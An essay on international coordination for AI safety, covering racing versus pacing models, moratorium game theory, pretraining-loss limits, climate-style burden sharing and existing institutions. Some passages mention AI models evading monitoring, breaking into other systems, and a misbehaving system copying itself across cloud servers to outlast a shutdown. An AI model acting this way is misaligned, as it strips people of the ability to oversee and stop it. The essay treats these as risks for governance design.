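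Between the cutoffs, both firms would do better if both paced than if both raced, but neither can secure that result by slowing down alone, because the other may keep racing. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, for example, two firms that are level would each earn 0.40 years of their current profits by pacing and 0.34 by racing.

When one firm is ahead, pacing requires the leader to hold back while its rival catches up, after which both advance as the safe level rises. The leader will do this only if AI is not already too far above the safe level. Otherwise, safety would take so long to catch up, with the danger continuing meanwhile, that the leader would rather keep racing. Firms that delay cooperation may therefore lose the chance for it.

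Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only when they are released, six months after they are built. If g is 0.5, a firm that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival could react. With the values above, the paper's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about one month if the hazard is 0.6, three months if it is 0.75 and seven months if it is 0.9. They cannot sustain it at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but can at any delay if the hazard is above the upper one.

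Real delays are long enough to matter. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic published results in December 2026 for three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The August model had therefore stayed inside the company for at least three months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. Anthropic plans to do this, and to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

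The model assumes that both firms can tell what the safe level is. If one firm thought safety research was further along than the other did, it might speed up in good faith, and the other might think it was cheating.

### When a moratorium suits both states

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) often say that no state would stop while its rival continued. Roussel and colleagues argue that stopping can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause until AI is safe. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be larger than 1 because losing control of AI could do more harm than winning does good.

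Take a simplified case in which the states are level, a racing state always beats a pausing one, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose the loser gets nothing, so W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets

0.85 − 0.15 × C

which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3. Pausing is then the best response to a rival that pauses. If W is 0.7, so that the loser still gets 0.3, a C of about 1.3 is enough. But if the rival races, pausing alone is pointless in this case, since the state would lose the contest and still face the 15 per cent risk. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable.

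Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust" and find three others in the full model:

- In "Safe Harmony", catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause, whatever the other does.
- In "Preemption", both race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. This is most likely when the states are nearly level.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses but the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

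Uncertainty can help in this model, whereas it ruined cooperation in the climate experiments, because the players are unsure about different things. A state has less reason to race if it doubts it can win, but if it is unsure where the danger begins, it also has less reason to think its own restraint will prevent a disaster. AI involves both kinds of doubt, so more uncertainty does not necessarily favour a moratorium.

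The model's pause also removes all of the risk, which is optimistic, because a pause that ended before researchers had solved the problem would leave some of it. Leaders' choices depend on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think the belief that it would be very bad is spreading, and cite open letters and polls from 2023 and 2025. More recently, the heads of several rival companies backed Amodei's call for slower development, though they don't decide what governments do.

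### Who has to hold back?

Actors contribute to a moratorium by holding back, so only those who could otherwise cross the limit can contribute. A country without advanced chips can sign, but that doesn't make anyone safer yet. A limit just above today's best models might at first require only a few companies to hold back. Developers of open-weight models, at their usual pace, would reach that limit about three to six months after those companies would have, so a longer pause would need them too.

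Cheaper training also increases the number of actors who must take part. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, often far fewer. A limit on computing power set at that level would not have covered those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

One defector could undo everyone else's restraint if the danger follows the weakest-link rule. If the developers' risks add up instead, as in Gan's model, those who hold back still lower the total risk.

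A defector may also gain more the longer the others wait. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a limit on new models doesn't stop companies from discovering better ways to train them. After a year, a company that broke the agreement could use a year's worth of discoveries at once, and so could anyone who stole them. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit this research as well. They still think a limit on models alone would do more good than harm, because it would gain time and governments or companies could lift it gradually.

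### Can anyone measure a capability limit?

Developers can hold back at a common limit only if they can tell when a model has reached it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.69 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, about as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely options. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

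Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear when loss is between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Models could pass through that range quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the range would take 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

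Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published his own company's figures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) summarises them:

1. Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
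2. A company could make its loss look worse without making its model any weaker, at almost no cost.
3. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned AI.

The first drawback is serious. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

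Comparing companies is also difficult. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Under a rule that loss per token may not fall below 0.70, only the second model would be in breach. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would largely solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble such a set.

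They are more worried about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable despite having an infinitely bad loss. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would need to inspect the training methods and data.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger than loss, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy and would count doubtful cases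 as capability work, because missing such work is worse than including too much.

None of these measures shows where disaster begins. The climate experiments suggest that an agreed number won't prevent free-riding by itself, because going slightly past it adds little danger. But rivals can penalize a company for exceeding it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a breach, provided both prefer pacing to a race. A breach then leaves a company much worse off, wherever the true threshold lies. The threat works only if rivals can detect a breach quickly, which they could not do if a company could disguise its model's loss.

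## Can the burden of AI safety be shared as it is for the climate?

States that agreed to limit AI would still have to decide who bears the burden. Climate negotiators have argued over the same question for more than thirty years, so their treaties are an obvious model. The burden of protecting the climate is fairly easy to divide because the climate is a summation good. A tonne of carbon dioxide cut in Poland helps Japan as much as a tonne cut in Japan.

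Countries can therefore trade emissions cuts. Suppose Japan and Poland must each cut 10 million tonnes, and a tonne costs $60 to cut in Japan and $20 in Poland. Acting separately, they would spend $800 million. If Poland makes all the cuts, they spend $400 million for the same reduction in emissions. If Japan pays Poland $40 a tonne to make Japan's share of the cuts, Japan saves $200 million and Poland makes a $200 million profit, which covers the cost of its own cuts.

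Trading lowers the total cost but doesn't determine who should pay it. The UN climate convention of 1992 addressed this with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, every country has a duty to act, but rich countries should do more because they have emitted more and can afford more.

### What Kyoto and Paris achieved

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle strictly. Industrialised countries had to cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average in 2008–12, and developing countries didn't have to cut at all. Countries could trade their allowances or earn credits by paying for cuts in developing countries.

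Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judged that Kyoto failed to make countries join, comply or cut emissions deeply. The United States never ratified it. Russia received more allowances than it needed, so other countries could comply by buying the surplus without anyone cutting emissions. In 2005 Canada's emissions were 30 per cent above its limit, and Canada later left the treaty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. But it could refuse to accept a strict target for that period, so the penalty had little force.

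Credits also created a bad incentive for factories that made one refrigerant and produced a powerful greenhouse gas, HFC-23, as a by-product. The factories could earn almost twice as much from credits for reducing HFC-23 as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more of both. Barrett cites an estimate that countries could have phased out the gas for less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

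Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and nobody punishes a country that misses it. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's annual assessment, emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. Not all of this slowdown is due to the agreement, because solar and wind power also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after an overshoot, would take a cut of 45 per cent.

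Countries still disagree about who should do what. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that they failed to agree on a planned pact at the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an account from an advocacy network, blames the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were unhappy with the text for other reasons, including its provisions on climate finance and the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports.

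### How many countries have a burden to share?

Frontier AI is far more concentrated than emissions. The table combines emissions data from Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) with estimates from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* of where AI computing power is located.

| | Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 | AI computing power added since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.1% | 72% |
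| China | 29.5% | About 10% |
| All other countries | 59.4% | About 18% |

One standard measure of concentration is the number of countries with equal shares that would give the same level of concentration. That number is between eight and nine for emissions and just under two for AI computing.

A climate treaty needs small emitters because there are so many of them. ECIU's *'We're only 1% of emissions'* found articles mentioning a country's share of around 1 per cent in countries that together emit a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide. In AI, countries other than the United States and China have a combined share of 18 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent each on average. Most countries have almost no frontier development to slow down.

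The figures for AI are rough and show where the chips are, not who owns them or what they are used for. Epoch AI notes that the top developers don't use much of the world's AI computing power, and smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's total. But none of this would make AI computing as widely spread as emissions.

The concentration of AI development in two countries should make agreement easier in one respect, since Barrett (1998) argued that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation. But a formula for dividing the work among 190 countries would assign nearly all of it to those two, which are rivals.

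### Can one country's safety replace another's?

Suppose two countries each have one developer with a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a treaty requires each country to halve that risk. One country finds this too expensive and instead pays the other to eliminate its own risk. If safety worked like emissions, the trade would make no difference to the world.

| Source of the danger | Total risk if each halves its own | Total risk after the trade |
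|---|---|---|
| Either developer, independently | 9.75% | 10% |
| Both developers, because of one shared unknown | 5% | 10% |
| Only the developer in the country that pays | 5% | 10% |
| Only the developer in the country that is paid | 5% | 0% |

Safety effort in one country is a good substitute for effort in another only when the risks are independent. If both risks depend on the same unknown, such as how hard alignment is, then paying another country to take precautions in one's place doubles the danger. If only the most capable system is dangerous, the effect of the payment depends on which country has that system. It may well be the country that pays, since precautions are most burdensome for a developer that could lose the contest for leadership by slowing down.

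A trade also needs a unit, and AI safety has no equivalent of the tonne. Emissions are measured in tonnes, even though two major estimates of the 2025 total differ by about 6 per cent, at 55 billion and 58.4 billion. Spending is a poor measure of safety work, because much of that work is also product work. Paying for results could repeat the HFC-23 mistake, because a laboratory that earned a credit for each dangerous behaviour it removed from its models would have a reason to train models with more of them.

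Climate harm also builds up gradually. According to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. A country that misses a climate target does some damage but can partly make up for it by cutting more later, whereas a developer that loses control of a very capable system may not get a chance to repair any of the harm.

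The contrast is only partial, because warming can also cause irreversible changes, such as those to ice sheets, and much of the harm from AI builds up gradually. A government that meets only half of its target for reducing AI-assisted fraud, for example, has still helped its citizens. Climate-style targets, which countries can miss and then tighten, would suit harms like this much better than they suit a catastrophe.

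### The parts that do add up

Some contributions to AI safety roughly add up, so countries could share their cost much as they do for the climate. Research funding is the simplest case, since a dollar buys the same research whoever gives it. If countries split a $1 billion fund by their share of AI computing, the United States would pay $720 million, China about $100 million and everyone else about $180 million. But the fund would lose most of its money if the United States refused to pay.

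Incident reports add up too. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every million uses, and ten countries each use it 100,000 times. Each country has just under a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure, but the chance that at least one of them sees it is 63 per cent. A report is equally useful whichever country it comes from, so countries without any frontier developers can make a real contribution, though companies may be reluctant to report failures that embarrass them.

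Testing capacity adds up across teams as long as they divide the work. Five teams that can each examine eight models a year can cover 40 models, but only eight if they all choose the same famous ones. A country where experts are expensive could pay for testers elsewhere and lose little, except where the tests involve military secrets.

Barrett recommended separate climate agreements for different gases and industries, because a treaty that covers everything is only as strong as the part that is hardest to enforce. His advice also applies to AI. States could share the cost of research and testing now, without first agreeing on who must slow down.

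### What rich countries owe poorer ones

Poorer countries have a claim to help even where no formula can divide the cost of safety. In climate policy, the argument is that rich countries caused most of the problem and can better afford to deal with it. Both reasons also apply to AI. A testing centre that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the budget of a government that spends $10 billion, but 0.0002 per cent of the budget of one that spends $5 trillion. Blomquist and colleagues add that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use it can leave decisions about safety to a few governments.

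This argument doesn't depend on how contributions combine. A hospital in Kenya that relies on an American model needs to know when the model gives dangerous advice, whether or not the hospital's precautions benefit other countries. Where the weakest-link rule applies, rich countries also have a selfish reason to help poorer ones, as they did with smallpox.

A poor country might have better uses for the money, such as vaccines or clean water. That is a good reason to let its government choose how to spend the aid, but not to withhold it. Donors might also treat aid as a substitute for controlling their own developers. Paying for an emissions cut abroad can be a fair substitute for making one at home, but paying for AI precautions abroad often isn't, so help for poorer countries should add to precautions at home.

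### Why the ozone treaty worked better

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, offers a different model. By Barrett's account, it had already reduced greenhouse gases four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. Under its version of differentiated responsibilities, poorer countries got more time but had to reach the same end point as everyone else, and rich countries paid the poorer countries' costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by mid-2007.

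Its members also agreed not to trade the gases, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. To see how this changes incentives, suppose eleven countries trade with one another, and each trading partner is worth $1 billion a year to a country. Joining a treaty costs each country $3 billion a year more than it gains from its own cuts, so without a trade rule none joins. Now suppose that members trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If k of the other ten countries have joined, a country's net gain from joining, in billions of dollars, is

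k − (10 − k) − 3 = 2k − 13

With six other members, joining still costs the country $1 billion. With seven it gains $1 billion, and with ten it gains $7 billion. Seven is the tipping point, beyond which everyone wants to join. The free-riding problem has become a coordination problem in which the stable outcomes are that every country joins or that none does.

A treaty can get past the tipping point by taking effect only once enough countries, eight in this example, have ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, say that the Montreal Protocol set such a minimum, and cite evidence that early members caused others to join. The members never had to carry out their threat to cut off trade.

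Barrett and Dannenberg also tested such links between trade and a public good in the laboratory. When a single player could impose the link on the whole group, groups tried it more often but coordinated less successfully. Groups did better overall when the link needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Outsiders can retaliate with tariffs, which makes cooperation harder, and a promise not to retaliate isn't credible.

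The Montreal Protocol had other advantages. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes for the gases, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. DeSombre calls the case "remarkably particular" in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

### Could trade in chips do the same for AI?

Advanced chips are the most promising equivalent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI (2026). A group of countries that controlled this supply could sell only to those that accepted common safety rules. Buyers would struggle to find another source, as Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

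The United States would have to belong to the group, since it has most of the chips and the others could hardly force it to join. China would also need to gain something by joining. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so a threat to end those sales would be less effective, and the group would probably have to offer China chips that it can't buy now. Those chips would strengthen a rival, a danger that didn't arise when countries gained access to refrigerators under the Montreal Protocol.

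The trade at stake must also be worth more than the advantage of staying out. If staying out of the treaty in the example saved $11 billion instead of $3 billion, no country would join even if all the others had. A state that expects leadership in AI to bring decisive power may value that leadership more than any amount of trade.

Customs officers would need to recognise the products they are meant to stop. Montreal's negotiators planned to ban products made using the gases as well as products containing them, but dropped the ban on products made using them after experts found it impracticable. AI has the same problem, because officers couldn't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer had skipped a safety test. Chips are easier to control than AI services, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into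 China through 2025. It still doubts that smuggling could close most of the gap between Chinese and American companies.

The largest difference is that the ozone negotiators had substitutes for the gases they banned. The companies that made the old gases were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market for the one it closed. A reliable and cheap way to align highly capable AI could have a similar effect, because companies that sold safe systems would profit from a ban on unsafe ones.

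## Which international institutions fit which part of AI safety?

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries that had not joined suited the ozone problem well, but AI safety has several parts, and an institution that suits one may do little for another. For example, a joint research programme mainly needs money, while a pause in development needs inspectors.

### Barrett's guide

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett linked each type of public good to the help countries need to supply it. AI Impacts reproduced his table, which is shortened here. He calls best-shot goods "single best effort" and summation goods "aggregate effort."

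| Type of good | Why countries need to cooperate | Do they need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? | Usual institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | To decide what to do and who pays | Yes, if they provide the good together | Not normally | Organisations such as the UN; some treaties |
| Weakest link | To set minimum standards for everyone | Sometimes | Yes, unless they only need to coordinate | Decisions by consensus; Security Council resolutions; customary law |
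| Aggregate effort | To decide what each country does | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes | Treaties |
| Mutual restraint | To agree on what not to do | No | Yes | Treaties, norms, customary law |
| Coordination | To choose a common standard | No | No, once enough countries take part | Non-binding resolutions; some treaties |

Enforcement is easiest where countries already want to do what the agreement says. For example, a country that can stop an asteroid will want to, and no country gains by measuring time differently from the rest. The table marks cost sharing as unnecessary for restraint, which is too optimistic for AI, because somebody has to pay the inspectors who check that others are holding back.

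AI Impacts applied the table to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. It expected them to try seriously to solve the technical problem of control, provided they weren't racing. It worried more that a government that controlled such a system would keep the benefits for its own country or its leaders' allies. Other governments would fear this and race to build one first. That would leave less time for safety, so a failure of restraint could also undermine the technical effort.

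A world government could deal with both problems but would probably come too late, so AI Impacts looked to treaties and norms. Its example was the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, even when a nuclear power was fighting a state without them. The taboo grew partly from a shared understanding of how terrible nuclear war would be, and a similar understanding of AI might produce a similar taboo. But a state could train a dangerous model in secret, whereas it could not hide the use of a nuclear weapon. And because companies lead AI development in 2026, a norm among governments would have to apply to them too.

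Blomquist and colleagues divided safety work differently. They treated developing safety assessment standards as an aggregate effort, and basic safeguards and monitoring in every country as a weakest-link problem. They classed research breakthroughs as best-shot, such as better methods of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified.

How to classify standards is debatable, because Barrett's table puts common standards under coordination. Both classifications can be right, since the work of designing tests adds up across contributors, while agreeing to use the same tests is coordination. But coordination is easy only if following the standard is a small burden, and long tests are burdensome in a race.

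### Seven parts of AI safety

The table below extends the matching to seven parts of AI safety. A question mark means that the rule is disputed.

| Part | Likely rule | Who must take part | Main way it fails | Fitting institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Best-shot (?) | A few strong research teams with access to leading models | Everyone waits for someone else to pay, or the finder keeps the method secret | A jointly funded project that publishes its methods |
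| Evaluation standards | Coordination, with summation for the testing work (?) | Testing institutes and leading developers | Results that nobody can compare | A network of national institutes |
| Minimum safeguards | Weakest-link (?) | Every country with a developer of dangerous models | One lax developer | A standards body that helps weak regulators and can restrict market access |
| Security of model weights | Weakest-link | Companies whose models are ahead of the open-weight ones | One theft | Security audits under an agreement among a few governments |
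| Incident reporting | Summation | As many countries and companies as possible | Companies hide failures | A confidential reporting system with common categories |
| Restraint on dangerous development | Mutual restraint; how it combines is unclear (?) | Everyone who could cross the limit | Secret cheating | A treaty with inspections |
| Emergency response | Best-shot at the source, weakest-link after a system spreads (?) | The developer, cloud companies and affected governments | Nobody has the authority to act in time | A permanent alert system with powers agreed in advance |

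A joint project could fund alignment research whether progress comes from one breakthrough or from many small findings. But if each developer had to redo the research for its own models, the money would be better spent inside the companies.

Testers need common methods because small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). They add that national institutes would probably have to accept one another's results, since an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. A few institutes can start doing this, and others can join later.

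The dispute over minimum safeguards is about which danger matters most. The weakest-link rule fits misuse better than loss of control. If only the most capable system could escape its operators, a body that inspected every country would spend most of its time on developers who pose little danger.

Barrett listed securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good. Securing model weights is similar, since a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. But criminals have little reason to steal a secret model once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight one, so security rules matter most for the few companies that are ahead of the open-weight models. Those companies' governments could agree on security audits without waiting for anyone else.

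Incident reports can be combined only if people describe incidents in the same way. If one company records a model breaking into another system as a security incident and a second company records a similar break-in as a software bug, nobody will see that the two cases are alike. Companies may also prefer not to report incidents, so a reporting system needs to keep some information confidential and protect employees who speak up.

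Restraint requires everyone who could cross the limit to take part. At first, that may be only the United States, China and a handful of companies. If one of them stays out, the harm depends on whether the developers' risks add up or follow the weakest-link rule.

Emergency response can shift within hours from depending on the single best effort to depending on the weakest. Barrett classed stopping a disease outbreak at its source as a single best effort, and a developer that shuts down a misbehaving system in its own data centre likewise protects everyone. But once the system has copied itself to servers at 20 cloud companies, it will keep running if even one of them fails to notice and delete its copy. Governments could not negotiate a treaty that quickly, so they would have to agree beforehand on who can order a shutdown.

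### Four proposed bodies

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed four institutions, each modelled on existing ones:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on benefits and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It would have much less research to draw on than climate scientists do, and governments might try to influence its conclusions.
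- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. One model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its standards might take so long to agree that they would be out of date.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI for countries that lack it, much as Gavi does with vaccines. The same systems could help people do harm.
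- An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to leading models, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN. Companies might refuse access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the places where AI is built.

The Safety Project fits alignment research well. Ho and colleagues suggest that it publish its safety findings but license its other inventions cheaply to member states, which would give those states a private reason to fund it.

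The Commission doesn't match any row of the table, but it could help with restraint. In the climate experiments, uncertainty about where the danger begins ruined cooperation. A trusted scientific body might reduce that uncertainty, though nobody knows whether it could reduce it enough.

The Governance Organization would have the hardest job, because its tasks require different sets of members. Minimum safeguards may require nearly every country to take part, while restraint may require only a few. Ho and colleagues think small groups of leading or like-minded states could deal with urgent risks first, but warn that other countries may then be harder to recruit. Trade restrictions might persuade some of them to join. States bar flights from places without ICAO certification, and they could similarly refuse AI from countries that the organisation had not certified.

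### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a single treaty that would cover several rows of the table. It would apply to any model, civilian or military, trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and risk management. If national AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused. Inspectors could check data centres, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would need both the United States and China to take part.

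Governments wouldn't have to agree in advance on how capable a model must be to cause a disaster, because the institutes would judge each model separately. But governments would still need a threshold for deciding which models to examine. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold difference. The threshold would also have to fall as developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

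A harder problem is that the institutes can't yet do what the treaty requires. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement from the UK's institute that tests cannot certify a model as safe. A test may reveal a dangerous ability, but testers can't anticipate every way a model might do harm. The institutes may have to stop almost every large project if developers must prove that a model is safe, but they may act too late if they must prove the danger themselves.

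Scholefield and colleagues lean towards putting the burden on developers, who could support their case with several kinds of evidence, as other high-risk industries do. The institutes would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a state behind in the race would have a motive to call its rival's evidence insufficient.

### What exists in late 2026

Existing bodies are much weaker than the proposed ones. National AI institutes formed a network in 2024, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside testers, which covers topics such as how to choose tests and make results comparable. The network issues no binding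 rules, and China is not a member.

The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. The new name is more accurate, since the members work together on measurement. It is also easier to defend to governments that have become suspicious of the word "safety".

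Two scientific bodies assess the evidence. The UK's institute published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries. The UN General Assembly then created its own scientific panel. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the panel at 40 experts, who serve for three years and write one summary report a year. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. No more than two experts may share a nationality, and military AI is outside the panel's remit.

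The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for five minutes, the speeches would fill two eight-hour days. The UN has to support the panel and the Dialogue from its existing resources, though governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions.

The UN scientific panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel found that governments need evidence to act on AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also led the International AI Safety Report. Under a pure best-shot rule, the panel's report would add little to that earlier one, but governments that had no part in the earlier report may trust one from experts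 the General Assembly appointed.

The newest agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The call remains open to others. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI.

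The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing, publish findings that aren't sensitive, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a good deal of room to decide when it is appropriate. The text specifies no sum of money and no penalty for breaking a promise.

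*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury secretary had joined the talks and Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier.

| Body or agreement | Members | Powers | Money |
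|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Guidance on testing | Depends on what each government spends on its own institute |
| International AI Safety Report | Contributors from 33 countries in 2025 | Summarises research | The UK's institute published the 2025 edition |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | One non-binding report a year, plus short briefs | Existing UN resources and donations |
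| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and other interested groups | Discussion for up to two days a year | Existing UN resources and donations |
| Paris Call | At first, six countries and ten companies | Voluntary promises | None set aside |

These five bodies are best suited to evaluation standards, where countries can gain from common methods without being forced to adopt them. The Paris Call could also help with incident reports if companies keep their commitments. The largest gaps are in securing model weights and in restraint, because both need someone to check what companies do and none of the five can send inspectors.

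### Politics and the choice of forum

States often choose the forum that gives them the most influence, whether or not it fits the problem. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of advanced AI on 21 September 2026, but France did not sign. Seven weeks later it hosted the Paris Call. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom wants to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization.

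The United States prefers bodies it can steer. Its AI institute is part of the standards agency NIST (2026), which says the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States objected to the appointment of its experts in 2026. The panel can only write reports and has no authority over AI, but the Inquirer quotes an American official as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

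Such objections can still damage the panel. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this kind need both credible science and political support, and decline without them. Even a panel perfectly suited to its task would be of little use if the country with the most AI computing power ignored it.

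An institution less suited to a task may achieve more than a better-suited one if the right countries belong to it. The network of institutes includes the United States, and the Paris Call includes the two leading American developers. Neither includes China, so neither can yet support a shared pause, however good its methods are.

### When a general-purpose body is better

Blomquist and colleagues argue that a mismatch between an institution and a safety measure wastes time and money. If a measure works only when countries coordinate, concentrating on individual firms does little, and if a firm can carry it out alone, an international agreement is unnecessary. This advice is sensible when people know which case they face, but there are two good arguments for giving several tasks to one body.

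One argument for a single international body is that the parts of AI safety depend on one another. Countries can't enforce a limit on capabilities without a common way to measure them, and a pause achieves less if thieves can steal a model and continue developing it. A single body can also arrange trades that separate ones can't. Suppose a research project is worth $4 billion to country A but costs country B $1 billion in lost secrets, while inspections are worth $4 billion to B but cost A $1 billion. If the countries consider the two separately, B rejects the project and A rejects the inspections. As a package, they leave each country $3 billion better off.

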